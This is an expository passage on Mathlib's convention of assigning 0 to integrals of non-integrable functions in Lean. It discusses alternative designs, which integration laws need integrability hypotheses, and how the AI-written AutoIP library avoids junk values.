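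The lintegral cannot directly represent the functions in a later step of the proof, which multiplies by polynomials that change sign. That step uses Bochner integrals, and Mathlib's theorem for swapping two of them requires integrability on the unit cube. To prove integrability, Liu and colleagues bounded the polynomial factors by constants, which left the positive function 1/(1 − (1 − xy)z). They had already computed its lintegral over the cube as 2ζ(3), which is finite.

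### Quantities that Mathlib lets be infinite

Mathlib also uses [0, ∞] for quantities that users might expect to be real numbers, such as the values of measures. Its first definition of variance was real-valued, and a version with values in [0, ∞] came later.

The variance of a random variable X is the mean of (X − 𝔼[X])², where 𝔼[X] is the mean of X. Mathlib originally defined it as a Bochner integral, which made it 0 whenever it should have been infinite. In *Definition of variance*, Jason KY. (2022) describes running into this problem while working on the weak law of large numbers, a theorem about averages of random variables. The usual proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality: for any c > 0, the probability that X differs from its mean by at least c is at most the variance divided by c². This bound holds trivially when the variance is infinite, but replacing the infinite variance with 0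 would falsely imply that X equals its mean with probability 1.

For example, let X be a random variable with density 2/x³ for x ≥ 1. Its mean is 2, but the mean of X² is the integral of 2/x from 1 to ∞, which diverges. The probability that X is at least 3 is 1/9, so X differs from its mean by at least 1 with positive probability. If the variance were 0, Chebyshev's inequality would be false, because it would bound that probability by 0.

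Jason KY. proposed defining the variance as a lintegral. Gouëzel objected that probability theory uses the variance as a real number all the time, and suggested the name `evariance` for an extended version. Jason KY. then asked whether the real variance could be `toReal` of the extended one, and Gouëzel saw no harm in that if most of the useful lemmas remained true.

Mathlib's *Variance of random variables* now has two definitions of variance. `evariance` is a lintegral and can be ∞, while `variance` is the real number obtained by applying `toReal` to `evariance`, which gives 0 if `evariance` is infinite. Chebyshev's inequality for `evariance` assumes only that X is almost everywhere strongly measurable. The version for `variance` also assumes that X² has a finite integral.

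The mean inside `evariance` is still a Bochner integral, so it is 0 if X is not integrable. If X is measurable but not integrable on a probability space, the extended variance is still infinite, because with the mean set to 0 it equals the lintegral of X², which is infinite.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability measure μ is from another, ν. It is the mean under μ of the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. Mathlib's *Kullback-Leibler divergence* defines it with values in [0, ∞], but uses a Bochner integral with explicit conditions instead of a lintegral. The divergence is ∞ if the logarithm is not integrable with respect to μ, or if μ is not absolutely continuous with respect to ν, meaning that some set has ν-measure zero but positive μ-measure. Otherwise, it is `ENNReal.ofReal` of the integral, plus a correction that vanishes for probability measures.

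The explicit ∞ matters for the theorem that the divergence is 0 exactly when the two measures are equal. Suppose μ gives each positive integer n the probability 6/(π²n²), and ν gives it 2⁻ⁿ. The logarithm of the ratio grows like n · log 2, and multiplying it by the probabilities under μ gives terms of order 1/n, whose sum diverges. The Bochner integral alone would give 0 for these different measures, but Mathlib's divergence is ∞.

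The choice of [0, ∞] also makes Gibbs' inequality trivial, since the inequality states that the divergence is never negative. This does not establish the inequality for the integral, because `ENNReal.ofReal` would turn a negative integral into 0. Mathlib therefore proves separately that the number inside `ENNReal.ofReal` is nonnegative.

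## Why was zero chosen, and what are the alternatives?

Mathlib's Bochner integral returns 0 for every function that is not integrable. Because Lean's functions are total, the developers had to pick some value. They could have picked a different one, or required a proof of integrability before anyone could write the integral. Users can't choose another version of the Bochner integral, although they can choose between a variance that may be infinite and one that is always a real number.

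### The case for zero

Default values are older than Lean. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, recalls that Boyer and Moore let the functions in their theorem prover return a neutral value outside their natural domain. Isabelle, which Paulson created, is among the systems that define x/0 as 0.

For division, zero is the only constant default that keeps the law (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c true when c = 0. If a library set a/0 to the same number d for every a, the law at c = 0 would become d = d + d, which is true only if d = 0. With d = 0, the law holds for every c, so users can apply it without proving c ≠ 0. The law a/a = 1 still needs a ≠ 0.

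A similar calculation leads to zero as the default value for the integral. Suppose every non-integrable function had the same integral J. If f is not integrable, then neither is 2f, so the rule ∫ 2f = 2 ∫ f would give J = 2J, and so J = 0. With this value, constants can be taken out of the integral whether or not the function is integrable.

Voss (2023), in *Opaque junk values for partial functions*, asked the Lean forum whether default values could be hidden so that nobody could use them in proofs. Winston Yin went further and suggested testing that Mathlib still compiles when someone changes its defaults. Gouëzel disagreed with the aim because he thought it desirable for theorems to rely on the defaults, which leaves users with fewer assumptions to check. Mario Carneiro made the same argument, writing "more hypotheses = more work".

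Proving integrability can take considerable work. Avigad, Hölzl and Serafin (2017), in *A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem*, describe a substitution rule in Isabelle for integrals with infinite endpoints. The rule requires separate proofs that the functions on both sides are integrable, whereas Mathlib's change-of-variables theorem assumes nothing about the integrand. Avigad and colleagues also proved that the integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to t tends to π/2 as t tends to infinity. This is a small calculus exercise on paper, but they had to prove that many functions were continuous or integrable, which they found "somewhat demoralizing". A default value would have saved only part of this work, because the proof exchanges two integrals, and that step requires integrability in Mathlib too.

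Zero has a drawback in analysis. Johan Commelin remarked in Voss's thread that x/0 = 0 has plenty of good algebraic reasons behind it but is garbage topologically. The integral of 1/x from ε to 1 has the same topological problem, since it grows without bound as ε decreases to 0 but is assigned the value 0 at ε = 0.

### Correct proofs and misleading statements

Boldt's first worry, that a default value could be hidden deep inside a proof, is unfounded. Paulson calls a definition like x/0 = 0 conservative. The function it defines may differ from ordinary division, but it is well defined, and a theorem that does not mention division is safe.

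In the 2023 thread, Eric Wieser and Kevin Buzzard explained this by renaming the function. Suppose a proof introduces a function foo(x, y) that equals x/y if y ≠ 0 and 0 otherwise. Nobody would object, because anyone may define a function by cases. Lean's division is this function written with a familiar symbol. Likewise, if a theorem about prime numbers does not involve integrals, directly or through its definitions, its proof can use the integral's default value without changing the theorem's meaning.

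If the statement does contain an integral or a division, the reader has to know what the symbol means. Patrick Johnson said he would not find the formalization of a big theorem convincing if its statement used Lean's division. Buzzard replied that the problem isn't specific to division, since a reader has to check every definition in a statement anyway. Buzzard's 2020 essay *Division by zero in type theory: a FAQ* makes the related point, quoted by Johnson, that mathematicians don't divide by 0, so in practice they never notice the difference between Lean's division and the usual one.

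Boldt's other objection is harder to answer this way. When he sees a/b = 0, he concludes that a = 0 without considering that b might be 0. When he sees a formula for an integral, he assumes that the function is integrable. A reader will look up the definition of an unfamiliar name like foo, but has no reason to look up the integral sign. Bhavik Mehta conceded this risk when he spoke of correct proofs of dubious statements.

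The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part ½. James Hanson pointed out that if Mathlib's junk value for ζ(1) had been 0, an innocent-looking formal version of the hypothesis would be trivially false. The value is not 0, and Mathlib's statement excludes the point 1 anyway.

Two maintainers answered Boldt's question about whether the advantages outweigh the risk. Jireh Loreaux accepted that readers may misinterpret statements but thought the convention was worth it. Riccardo Brasca agreed that the convention is not perfect, but said experience had shown that every solution that looks better at first turns out to be worse.

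### Three definitions of the integral

Mathlib's developers have changed the definition of the integral twice, each time reducing the number of functions that get the default value. *A formalization of the change of variables formula for integrals in mathlib* (Gouëzel, 2022) describes the changes.

Under the first definition, every non-measurable function had integral 0. This worked well until the developers reached the fundamental theorem of calculus. If f and g are continuous on [a,b] and g is the derivative of f there, the integral of g over [a,b] should be f(b) − f(a). With the first definition this was false, because the theorem has no hypotheses on g outside [a,b], and g could be non-measurable there.

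For example, let f(x) = x, and let g equal 1 on [0,1]. Outside that interval, let g be the indicator of the Vitali set V shifted right by 2. The integral of g over [0,1] should be 1. But restricting the measure to [0,1] changes the sizes of sets, not which sets are measurable, so g was still non-measurable and its integral was 0. Lean did not accept the false theorem, and the first version in Mathlib also assumed that g was measurable on the whole line.

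To remove this hypothesis, the developers changed the definition to require only that f agree almost everywhere with a measurable function. The integral of f is then the integral of that function. In the example, g agrees with the indicator of [0,1] on [0,1], and the restricted measure is zero outside [0,1], so the integral of g is 1. Under the new definition, two functions that agree almost everywhere always have the same integral.

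Gouëzel later needed this change for a general change-of-variables theorem. The theorem uses derivatives along a set, and these derivatives may not be unique where the set is thin. Its formula can therefore contain a function that is non-measurable only because of its values on a set of measure zero.

The third definition dropped the requirement that the target space be second-countable, which for a normed space means that some countable set of vectors comes arbitrarily close to every vector. This requirement had ruled out some applications in complex analysis and spectral theory. Mathlib now requires functions to be almost everywhere strongly measurable, as described above. Gouëzel concludes that definitions are hard to get right the first time and should be designed around the theorems they make possible.

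### Other designs

All three definitions kept zero as the default. Other designs treat the integral of 1/x over (0,1) differently:

| Design | Integral of 1/x over (0,1) |
|---|---|
| total function with default zero | 0 |
| total function with an unspecified default | a real number that nobody can determine |
| relation "f has integral c" | the relation is false for every real c |
| integral that takes a proof of integrability | impossible to write |
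| extended values | ∞ |
| option type | `none` |

**An unspecified default** seems closest to "undefined". Isabelle has a constant `undefined` in every type, which stands for a fixed but unknown value. On the Isabelle mailing list, Kerber asked why 1/0 is 0 instead of something unspecified. René Thiemann answered that some convenient equations would need hypotheses if the value were unspecified. For example, (b/c) · a = (b · a)/c would be provable only for c ≠ 0.

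Leaving the value unspecified would still allow some strange theorems. If a/0 is always the same unknown number, then 5/0 = 2/0 is provable. Making the unknown number depend on a prevents this. But Gabriel Ebner pointed out in Voss's thread that (a/b)² + 1 > 0 is provable even when b = 0, because it holds for all numbers. Leaving the integral of a non-integrable function unspecified would cause the same problem, and taking constants out of an integral would then require a proof of integrability.

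Metamath, a proof system based on set theory, comes closer to leaving x/0 undefined, because the domain of its division function excludes pairs with denominator 0. However, Carneiro explained that x/0 still equals the empty set, the value Metamath assigns whenever a function is applied outside its domain.

**A relation** "f has integral c" is true only if the integral exists and equals c. Isabelle has one called `has_integral` for the gauge integral, which also covers some functions that are not Lebesgue integrable. In *Definite integrals, II*, Paulson (2025) considers the integral of 1/√(1 − x²) from −1 to 1, which is π. With the gauge integral, a single `has_integral` statement expresses both that the function is integrable and that its integral is π. For the Lebesgue integral, Paulson proves a theorem with these as two separate conclusions. Isabelle also has the relation `has_bochner_integral`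 for Lebesgue integrals, but he calls it "a bit clunky" on the real line.

A relation gives the user no expression for the integral. The rule for sums becomes "if f has integral a and g has integral b, then f + g has integral a + b", and every integral in a formula needs its own name and hypothesis. The variance of X, for instance, is a number v such that (X − m)² has integral v, where m is a number such that X has integral m. Defining ∫ f as the number c for which the relation holds restores an expression, but ∫ f then needs a junk value when no such c exists, and statements again need explicit integrability hypotheses. The central limit theorem of Avigad and colleagues, for example, assumes that the random variables and their squares are integrable, in addition to the equations for the mean and variance.

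Mathlib has both a total function and a relation, `HasDerivAt`, for derivatives. For integrals, a user can get the effect of such a relation by stating `Integrable f μ` together with the integral's value.

**An integral that takes a proof** would have two inputs, a function f and a proof `hf` that f is integrable. Paulson traces this idea to AUTOMATH, de Bruijn's early proof-checking language, where division could take two numbers and a proof that the second is not zero. According to *Adventures in Formalization 4* (Mulligan, 2015), the proof assistant Agda uses this design for division and tries to find the proof itself. PVS, another proof assistant, achieves a similar result with a type of nonzero numbers and lists conditions for the user to prove.

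Mathlib also has a division of this kind, called `divp`, and Loreaux suggested that Boldt use it to write 1/(2/3 + 4/5). This takes separate proofs that 3, 5, and 2/3 + 4/5 are not zero. The last proof is about an expression that contains the first two proofs.

Requiring a proof of integrability also makes calculation harder. If f = g, a user may want to replace f by g inside an integral, but `hf` is a proof about f, so the new expression may not be well formed. Johnson warned in Voss's thread that Lean's rewriting command would fail all the time for this reason. Wieser added that many lemmas would need two versions, depending on the direction in which they are used. In the rule for sums, for example, proofs that f and g are integrable give a proof that f + g is integrable, but the converse fails. If f is 1/x and g is −1/x on (0,1), the sum is integrable but neither function is.

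Reid Barton nevertheless preferred this design and called Mathlib's received wisdom "just wrong". He argued that users almost always need to know that an expression is well defined, so they have to prove it at some point. If the proof is part of the expression, automated tools can find it later.

Requiring a proof of integrability for every integral would create a problem for double integrals that better tools couldn't solve. On the square where 0 ≤ x < 1 and 0 < y < 1, let k(x, y) be 1/y if x = 0, and 0 otherwise. This function is zero except on a line segment, which has area zero, so its integral over the square is 0. If we compute it as a double integral, integrating over y first, the inner integral is 0 for every x > 0, but at x = 0 it is the integral of 1/y, which diverges. On paper, this doesn't matter because it happens at only one point. But if the integral required a proof of integrability,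 we couldn't write the inner integral as a function of x on the whole interval, because no such proof exists at x = 0. With Mathlib's default, the inner integral is 0 there too, and the outer integral has the correct value, 0.

**Extended values** work well for functions that are never negative, as in the lintegral, but functions that change sign can lead to ∞ − ∞. Ordinary identities such as x + y − x = y also fail when x is infinite. Functions can also take values in a general normed space, which has no natural infinite value.

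**An option type** adds one extra element, `none`, to the real numbers. The integral of an integrable function would be `some c`, where c is its value, and any other integral would be `none`. Since `none` is not a number, addition, multiplication and inequalities would have to be extended to include it. Equations could still be misleading. Because `none = none` is true, the integrals of 1/x and 1/x² over (0,1) would be equal, as they are with default zero.

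Free logics avoid such equations by treating "defined" as a basic notion, so that even x = x can fail if x is undefined. IMPS, a proof assistant from the 1990s, used a logic of this kind. In reply to Kerber's question, Paulson wrote that these systems never catch on because they are tiresome to use, as the user generally has to show that every part of an expression is defined.

Adding any of these designs to Mathlib alongside the existing integral would also create more work. Avigad and colleagues added an integral between two endpoints to Isabelle and called it a "mixed blessing". It simplified many theorems, but it needed its own library of supporting facts and sometimes translations to and from the other integrals.

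### When AI writes the proofs

Most of these drawbacks affect whoever writes the proofs. In 2023, Buzzard observed that mathematicians see at once that √(x² + 1) is not zero, but that automating the proofs of such facts sounded hard. AI agents can now do much of this work.

In AutoIP, their library written by AI agents, Clason and colleagues therefore aim instead to define each new function only on its natural domain, and they add hypotheses to exclude Mathlib's junk values. This makes the proofs longer, but they think the extra length matters little because no human writes them. They estimate that one premium AI subscription for three months would have been enough to write the whole library, which has about 22,000 lines of Lean, excluding tests. They do not measure how much of that length comes from avoiding junk values.

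They are mainly concerned that the reader has to know the junk value of every function in a statement. One of their lemmas assumed that a subspace V had a larger dimension than a subspace U. The agents expressed dimension with a Mathlib function that returns 0 for infinite-dimensional spaces. The assumption was then false for every infinite-dimensional V, so the formal lemma did not cover these spaces, although the original did.

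A junk value also made AutoIP's proofs harder in one case. The Moore–Penrose inverse generalizes the inverse of a matrix, and for some operators on infinite-dimensional spaces it is defined only for some inputs. The agents first extended it to all inputs by giving it the value 0 outside its natural domain. This function was not linear on the whole space, so every use of linearity required a proof that the inputs were in the domain. Clason and colleagues had it redefined as a linear map on that domain, which took several hours of computation. They report that Scott Armstrong's instructions for AI agents, published in October 2026, also forbid new definitions from introducing junk values.

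Both rules concern new definitions, and neither requires Mathlib to change its integral. Etienne Marion advised Boldt to add the hypotheses one would expect on paper, which is also what AutoIP does with Mathlib's functions. The maintainers' convention allows this, since Mathlib's lemmas without an integrability hypothesis still apply in the proof of a theorem that assumes integrability. If Mathlib's lemmas all assumed integrability, people would have to prove it even when they did not need it.

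The convention saves work for people who write proofs but creates work for people who read statements. In AutoIP, agents write the proofs and humans review only the statements, so the humans do the extra work and gain little. Mathlib's reviewers also read the proofs and judge their quality, so every additional side condition gives them more to read.

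## Which laws of integration hold without integrability?

An equation between two integrals needs no integrability hypothesis if one function is integrable exactly when the other is. If both are integrable, the ordinary proof works. If neither is, Mathlib gives both integrals the default value 0, so the equation is 0 = 0. An equation that holds when both functions are integrable can fail only when exactly one of them is.

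### Equations that hold for every function

A function and its negative have the same absolute value, so −f is integrable exactly when f is. The lemma `integral_neg` therefore holds for every f, and for 1/x on (0,1) it reduces to 0 = −0. Mathlib has several other equations of this kind:

| Law | Lemma | Why no integrability hypothesis is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| ∫ (−f) = −∫ f | `integral_neg` | f and −f have the same norm |
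| ∫ c · f = c · ∫ f | `integral_const_mul` | for c ≠ 0, dividing c · f by c gives back f |
| ∫ f = ∫ g if f = g almost everywhere | `integral_congr_ae` | sets of measure zero do not affect integrability |
| the integral of f(x + d) from a to b is the integral of f from a + d to b + d | `integral_comp_add_right` | a shift preserves lengths |
| the integral of f(x) · g(y) over all pairs (x, y) is ∫ f · ∫ g | `integral_prod_mul` | explained below |

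The rule for constant factors, ∫ c · f = c · ∫ f, holds even when c = 0 and f is not integrable. For example, 1/x is not integrable on (0,1), but 0 · (1/x) is, and its integral is 0. The right side is also 0, because it is 0 times the default value.

Mathlib states a more general version, `integral_smul`, for scalars from a normed division ring, a number system in which every nonzero element has an inverse. According to a comment in the documentation, this is because c · f must be integrable exactly when f is, for c ≠ 0. The law can fail in other rings, such as pairs of real numbers multiplied component by component. There, c = (1, 0) is nonzero but has no inverse. If f(x) = (1, 1/x) on (0,1), then c · f is the constant (1, 0), and its integral is (1, 0). But f is not integrable because 1/x is not integrable on (0,1), so ∫ f = (0, 0) and c · ∫ f is also (0, 0). For such rings, Mathlib has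 a separate lemma that assumes f is integrable.

The same thing happens with complex-valued functions. Let f(x) = 1 + i/x on (0,1). The real part of f is the constant 1, with integral 1, but f is not integrable, so the real part of its integral is 0. The lemma for real parts on Mathlib's page on interval integrals therefore assumes `hf : IntervalIntegrable f μ a b`. The lemma for complex conjugates has no such hypothesis, since conjugation leaves the norm unchanged. More generally, in Mathlib a linear map that preserves norms commutes with the integral whether or not the function is integrable, but for an arbitrary continuous linear map the user has to prove integrability.

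The product law in the last row of the table holds for arbitrary real or complex f and g. Suppose f is not integrable. If g is 0 almost everywhere, both sides are 0. Otherwise the product cannot be integrable. If it were, f(x) · g(y) would be integrable in x for almost every y, including some y with g(y) ≠ 0, and dividing by g(y) would make f integrable. Both sides are therefore 0 again. According to the note to the change titled *"integral_prod_mul" for complex coefficients*, which extended the law from real to complex functions, the law does not extend to every Banach algebra. The pairs above provide a counterexample. If f(x) = (1, 1/x) and g(y) = (1, 0), the product has integral (1, 0), but ∫ f · ∫ g is (0, 0).

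The integral of a constant c equals the measure of the domain times c, even when that measure is infinite, as we saw above. The principle does not explain this law, because only one side of the equation is an integral. The law requires the target space to be complete, because in an incomplete space every integral is 0, but the product of a finite measure and c usually isn't. The addition law does not require completeness, because all its terms are integrals in the same space and are all 0 if that space is incomplete.

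### Change of variables

Substitution in an integral follows the same principle. Let s be a measurable subset of a finite-dimensional real vector space, and let f be injective on s, with derivative f′(x) at each point x of s. Mathlib's *Change of variables in higher-dimensional integrals* gives the formula

∫ over f(s) of g(y) dy = ∫ over s of |det f′(x)| · g(f(x)) dx

for every function g. In one dimension, the determinant is just the number f′(x).

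The standard textbook version, which Gouëzel quotes, assumes that g is integrable and concludes both that the new function is integrable and that the integrals agree. The formal equation contains no information about integrability. Boldt came across this equation as the last example in the Lean community's textbook and could not translate it into ordinary mathematics. He had a "weird fear" that one integral might be zero because it does not exist, while the other just happens to be zero.

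Gouëzel replied that Boldt was right, and that in a sanely written library such a theorem should have a "very nearby friend" about integrability. Mathlib has one, directly before the formula:

```lean
theorem integrableOn_image_iff_integrableOn_abs_det_fderiv_smul ... :
    IntegrableOn g (f '' s) μ ↔
      IntegrableOn (fun x => |(f' x).det| • g (f x)) s μ
```

Here `f '' s` is the image f(s), and the dots stand for the same hypotheses on s and f as in the formula. By the companion theorem, either both functions are integrable or neither is, which rules out the case Boldt feared. PlanetMath's *change of variables in integral on ℝⁿ* states in the theorem itself that if one integral does not exist, neither does the other.

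For example, let f(x) = x² on (0,1), so that f′(x) = 2x. Substituting y = f(x) turns g(y) into f′(x) · g(f(x)). If g(y) = 1/√y, the new function is 2x · 1/x = 2, and both integrals are 2. If g(y) = 1/y, the new function is 2x · 1/x² = 2/x. Neither 1/y nor 2/x is integrable on (0,1), so Mathlib gives both integrals the value 0.

Mathlib's change-of-variables formula for the lintegral holds for every function with values in [0, ∞]. Applied to the norm of g, it shows that the lintegrals on the two sides are equal, so one is finite exactly when the other is. The determinant may be 0 at some points of s, which makes the integrand over s zero there, whatever the value of g at the corresponding points of f(s). This doesn't affect the equality, because those points of f(s) form a set of measure zero by a version of Sard's lemma in the same file.

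Gouëzel's 2022 version of the formula assumed that g takes values in a complete space. Mathlib's current version drops this assumption. Both integrals lie in the same space, so if that space is incomplete, both are 0 and the formula still holds.

Some substitution rules have hypotheses that do not concern integrability. The rule for replacing x by cx divides by c on the right side and assumes c ≠ 0. For c = 0, the integral of f(cx) from a to b is (b − a) · f(0), but the right side is 0 because Lean sets 0⁻¹ = 0. Mathlib also has a form of the rule that multiplies the left side by c instead, which holds for every c and every f.

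Measurability can also differ between the two sides. In probability, the mean of g(X) is the integral of g against the distribution of X. The lemma behind this, `integral_map`, does not require g to be integrable, but it does require g to be almost everywhere strongly measurable with respect to the distribution. Suppose X is a uniformly random point of [0,1), and the only measurable sets in the space where X takes its values are the empty set and the whole interval. Then g(x) = x is not measurable, so its integral against the distribution is 0, but g(X) is measurable as a function of the original random point and has mean ½.

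### Addition and order

The addition law, ∫ (f + g) = ∫ f + ∫ g, needs an integrability hypothesis for each term, because a single non-integrable term can make the sum non-integrable. In Mathlib's lemma `integral_add`, these hypotheses are `hf : Integrable f μ` and `hg : Integrable g μ`.

Let f(x) = 1/x and g(x) = 1 on (0,1). The sum f + g is not integrable, so its integral is 0, while the integrals of f and g add up to 0 + 1 = 1. The additivity law does not apply because its hypothesis `hf`, that f is integrable, is false.

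If exactly one of two functions f and g is integrable, their sum is not, since otherwise the other function would be a difference of two integrable functions and therefore integrable. The equation ∫(f + g) = ∫f + ∫g then holds only if the integrable function has integral 0. If neither function is integrable, their sum may still be integrable. On (0,1), the functions 1/x + 1 and −1/x add to 1, which has integral 1, but Mathlib gives each of them the integral 0.

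Integration normally preserves order, so if f ≤ g, then ∫ f ≤ ∫ g. On (0,1) we have 1 ≤ 1/x, but the integral of 1 is 1 and Mathlib's integral of 1/x is 0. The lemma `integral_mono` assumes `hf : Integrable f μ` and `hg : Integrable g μ`, and here `hg` fails. The assumption `hf` is also necessary, because −1/x ≤ −1 on (0,1), but the integrals are 0 and −1.

Other laws about the size of an integral fail in the same way if we drop their hypotheses. All the examples in this table are on (0,1):

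| Law | Lemma | False instance | Hypothesis that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| if f ≥ 0 and ∫ f = 0, then f = 0 almost everywhere | `integral_eq_zero_iff_of_nonneg` | f = 1/x has integral 0 | `hfi : Integrable f μ` |
| Markov's inequality: if f ≥ 0, then c times the measure of the set where f ≥ c is at most ∫ f | `mul_meas_ge_le_integral_of_nonneg` | for f = 1/x and c = 2, it gives 2 · ½ ≤ 0 | `hf_int : Integrable f μ` |
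| a nonnegative function has at least as large an integral over a larger set | `integral_mono_measure` | 1/x has integral log 2 over (½,1) but 0 over (0,1) | `hfi : Integrable f ν` |
| for f, g ≥ 0, ∫ f · g is at most √(∫ f²) · √(∫ g²) | `integral_mul_le_Lp_mul_Lq_of_nonneg` | for f = 1 and g = 1/√x, it gives 2 ≤ 1 · 0 | `hg : MemLp g (ENNReal.ofReal q) μ` |

In the third row, ν is the measure on the larger set. The last row is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the case p = q = 2 of Mathlib's lemma. With q = 2, `MemLp` requires g to be almost everywhere strongly measurable and g² to have a finite lintegral. The function g = 1/√x is integrable on (0,1), but g² = 1/x is not, so the integral of g² defaults to zero. A user who checked only the integrability of f, g and their product would miss the problem.

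### Joining intervals

On paper, the integral from a to b plus the integral from b to c is the integral from a to c. For 1/x with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2, the values found earlier break this rule: the two parts add up to 0 + log 2, but the integral from 0 to 2 is 0. The lemma `integral_add_adjacent_intervals` has one hypothesis for each part:

```lean
(hab : IntervalIntegrable f μ a b) (hbc : IntervalIntegrable f μ b c)
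```

Here `hbc` is true and `hab` is false.

The lemma allows the three endpoints in any order, so b need not lie between a and c. Without its hypotheses, the equation can therefore fail even when the function is integrable from a to c. For example, the integral of 1/x from 1 to 2 is log 2. Splitting it at 0 gives the integral from 1 to 0 plus the integral from 0 to 2. Mathlib assigns 0 to both because 1/x is not integrable on either interval, so neither hypothesis of the lemma holds.

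### The fundamental theorem of calculus

The fundamental theorem has two parts. One of them computes the integral of a derivative f′ from a to b as f(b) − f(a). The Lean community's textbook states it with two hypotheses:

```lean
(h : ∀ x ∈ [[a, b]], HasDerivAt f (f' x) x)
(h' : IntervalIntegrable f' volume a b)
```

`[[a, b]]` is the closed interval between a and b, whichever is larger, and `volume` is the standard measure. The hypothesis `h` is that f has derivative f′(x) at every point x of the interval.

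It may seem that `h` should be enough. But consider f(x) = x² sin(1/x²), with f(0) = 0. This function has a derivative everywhere. At 0 the derivative is 0, because f(x)/x lies between −|x| and |x|, and elsewhere it is

f′(x) = 2x sin(1/x²) − (2/x) cos(1/x²).

From 0 to 1, f increases by sin 1, or about 0.84. The term 2x sin(1/x²) in f′ is bounded, so it is integrable. The other term oscillates increasingly fast near 0, with growing amplitude. Substituting u = 1/x² turns the integral of its absolute value over (0,1) into the integral of |cos u|/u from 1 to ∞, which diverges. So f′ is not integrable, and Mathlib's integral of f′ from 0 to 1 is 0 instead of sin 1. This example satisfies all of `h`, so without `h'` the theorem would prove that 0 = sin 1. The integral of f′ from ε to 1 tends to sin 1 as ε tends to 0, and the gauge integral from 0 to 1 is also sin 1.

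In the other part of the theorem, F(u) is the integral of f from a to u, and the conclusion is that F′(b) = f(b). The textbook assumes `hf : Continuous f`. Without this hypothesis, we could take f(x) = 1/x and a = 0. Mathlib's integral of 1/x from 0 to u is 0 for every u, so F is constant and F′(1) = 0, but f(1) = 1. The formula fails at 1, even though f is smooth there, because f is not integrable near 0.

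### Limits

For each positive integer n, let fₙ(x) be the smaller of 1/x and n on (0,1). These functions increase with n and converge to 1/x at every point. The integral of fₙ is 1 + log n, where the 1 comes from the interval up to x = 1/n, on which fₙ = n, and the log n comes from the rest, on which fₙ = 1/x. These integrals grow without bound as n increases, but Mathlib's integral of the limit function 1/x is 0.

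The monotone convergence theorem for Bochner integrals, `integral_tendsto_of_tendsto_of_monotone`, assumes `hf : ∀ n, Integrable (f n) μ` and `hF : Integrable F μ`, where F is the limit. Here every fₙ is bounded and integrable, but F is not integrable. Without `hF`, the theorem would imply that 1 + log n tends to 0. The corresponding theorem for the lintegral requires only measurability, and it correctly gives ∞ as the limit.

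The dominated convergence theorem does not require the sequence to be monotone. The textbook's version assumes that all the Fₙ are almost everywhere strongly measurable (`hmeas`) and that a single integrable function bounds their norms (`hint` and `hbound`). Together these conditions imply that the Fₙ and their limit are integrable, so the theorem does not assume this directly. For the sequence fₙ above, any function that bounds all the fₙ must be at least 1/x, so it can't be integrable, and `hint` fails.

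`hmeas` is necessary even for bounded functions on a bounded interval. Let Fₙ = 1 + 1_V/n on [0,1), where 1_V is again the indicator of the Vitali set. The functions Fₙ never exceed 2 and converge uniformly to the constant 1. None of them is measurable in the required sense, so their integrals are all 0, but the integral of the limit is 1.

The integral of an integrable function over a set also tends to 0 as the measure of the set tends to 0. In Mathlib, this is the lemma `Integrable.tendsto_setIntegral_nhds_zero`, which has the hypothesis `hf : Integrable f μ`. For 1/x on (0,1), the interval from 1/n² to 1/n has length less than 1/n, but the integral over it is log n. This calculation doesn't involve the default value, so the law fails for 1/x in ordinary mathematics too.

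### Double integrals

Fubini's theorem lets us compute a double integral by integrating over one variable at a time, in either order. Mathlib's *Integration with respect to the product measure* states the theorem with the hypothesis `hf : Integrable f (μ.prod ν)`, where `μ.prod ν` is the measure on pairs, such as area in the plane.

The standard counterexample is

f(x, y) = (x² − y²)/(x² + y²)²

on the unit square, where x and y lie between 0 and 1. For fixed x > 0, the function y/(x² + y²) is an antiderivative of f in y, so the integral over y is 1/(x² + 1). The integral of this over x is π/4. Swapping x and y changes the sign of f, so integrating over x first gives −π/4. If f were integrable on the square, Fubini's theorem would make these two values equal. Since they differ, f is not integrable, and its double integral in Lean is 0.

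Lean thus gives three different values, π/4, −π/4 and 0, for integrals that a careless reader might treat as the same. The values π/4 and −π/4 come from ordinary integrals and match those computed on paper, and only the 0 is a default. Mathlib's theorem for exchanging the order of integration, `integral_integral_swap`, also requires integrability on the product space, so it can't be used to prove that π/4 = −π/4.

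Hyun (2025), in *Integral with two variables*, asked the Lean forum for a proof that an iterated integral over the plane equals the double integral. Rémy Degenne supplied one with an integrability hypothesis. Hyun thought the hypothesis was unnecessary, because both sides should be zero if the function is not integrable.

Degenne's counterexample uses a nonnegative function g of one variable with integral 1. Let f(x, y) = g(y) if x is between 0 and 1, and f(x, y) = 1 otherwise. This function is not integrable on the plane, so its double integral is 0. For x between 0 and 1, the inner integral over y is 1. For any other x, it is the integral of the constant 1 over the whole line, which Mathlib sets to 0. The outer integral is therefore 1. If we integrate over x first, the function equals 1 on two half-lines for each y, so every inner integral is 0 and the outer integral is also 0.

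On paper, all these integrals are infinite, whatever the order of integration. In Lean, a double integral can take the default value only as a whole, while an iterated integral contains a separate inner integral for each x, and each of these can take the default value independently.

By Mathlib's lemma `integrable_prod_iff`, a measurable function on the product is integrable if and only if it is integrable in y for almost every x and the integral of its norm over y is integrable in x. Degenne's function fails the first condition whenever x is outside [0,1]. The function on the unit square meets the first condition but fails the second, because the integral of its absolute value over y is 1/x − 1/(1 + x²), which is not integrable in x.

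### Inequalities that need fewer hypotheses

Some inequalities hold for every function because the default value satisfies them. The integral of a nonnegative function is nonnegative, with no further assumption, since 0 is nonnegative too. The same is true of the norm bound, which for real functions states that |∫ f| is at most ∫ |f|. Mathlib's lemma has no hypotheses at all:

```lean
theorem norm_integral_le_integral_norm (f : α → G) :
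    ‖∫ a, f a ∂μ‖ ≤ ∫ a, ‖f a‖ ∂μ
```

The inequality ‖∫ f‖ ≤ ∫ ‖f‖ holds for every function f. If f is integrable, then ‖f‖ is too, and this is the usual inequality. If f is not integrable, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0, because it is the integral of a nonnegative function. The two sides can differ in this second case. For example, if f equals 1 on a Vitali set in [0,1) and −1 on the rest of [0,1), then f is not measurable and its integral is 0, but its absolute value is the constant 1, which has integral 1.

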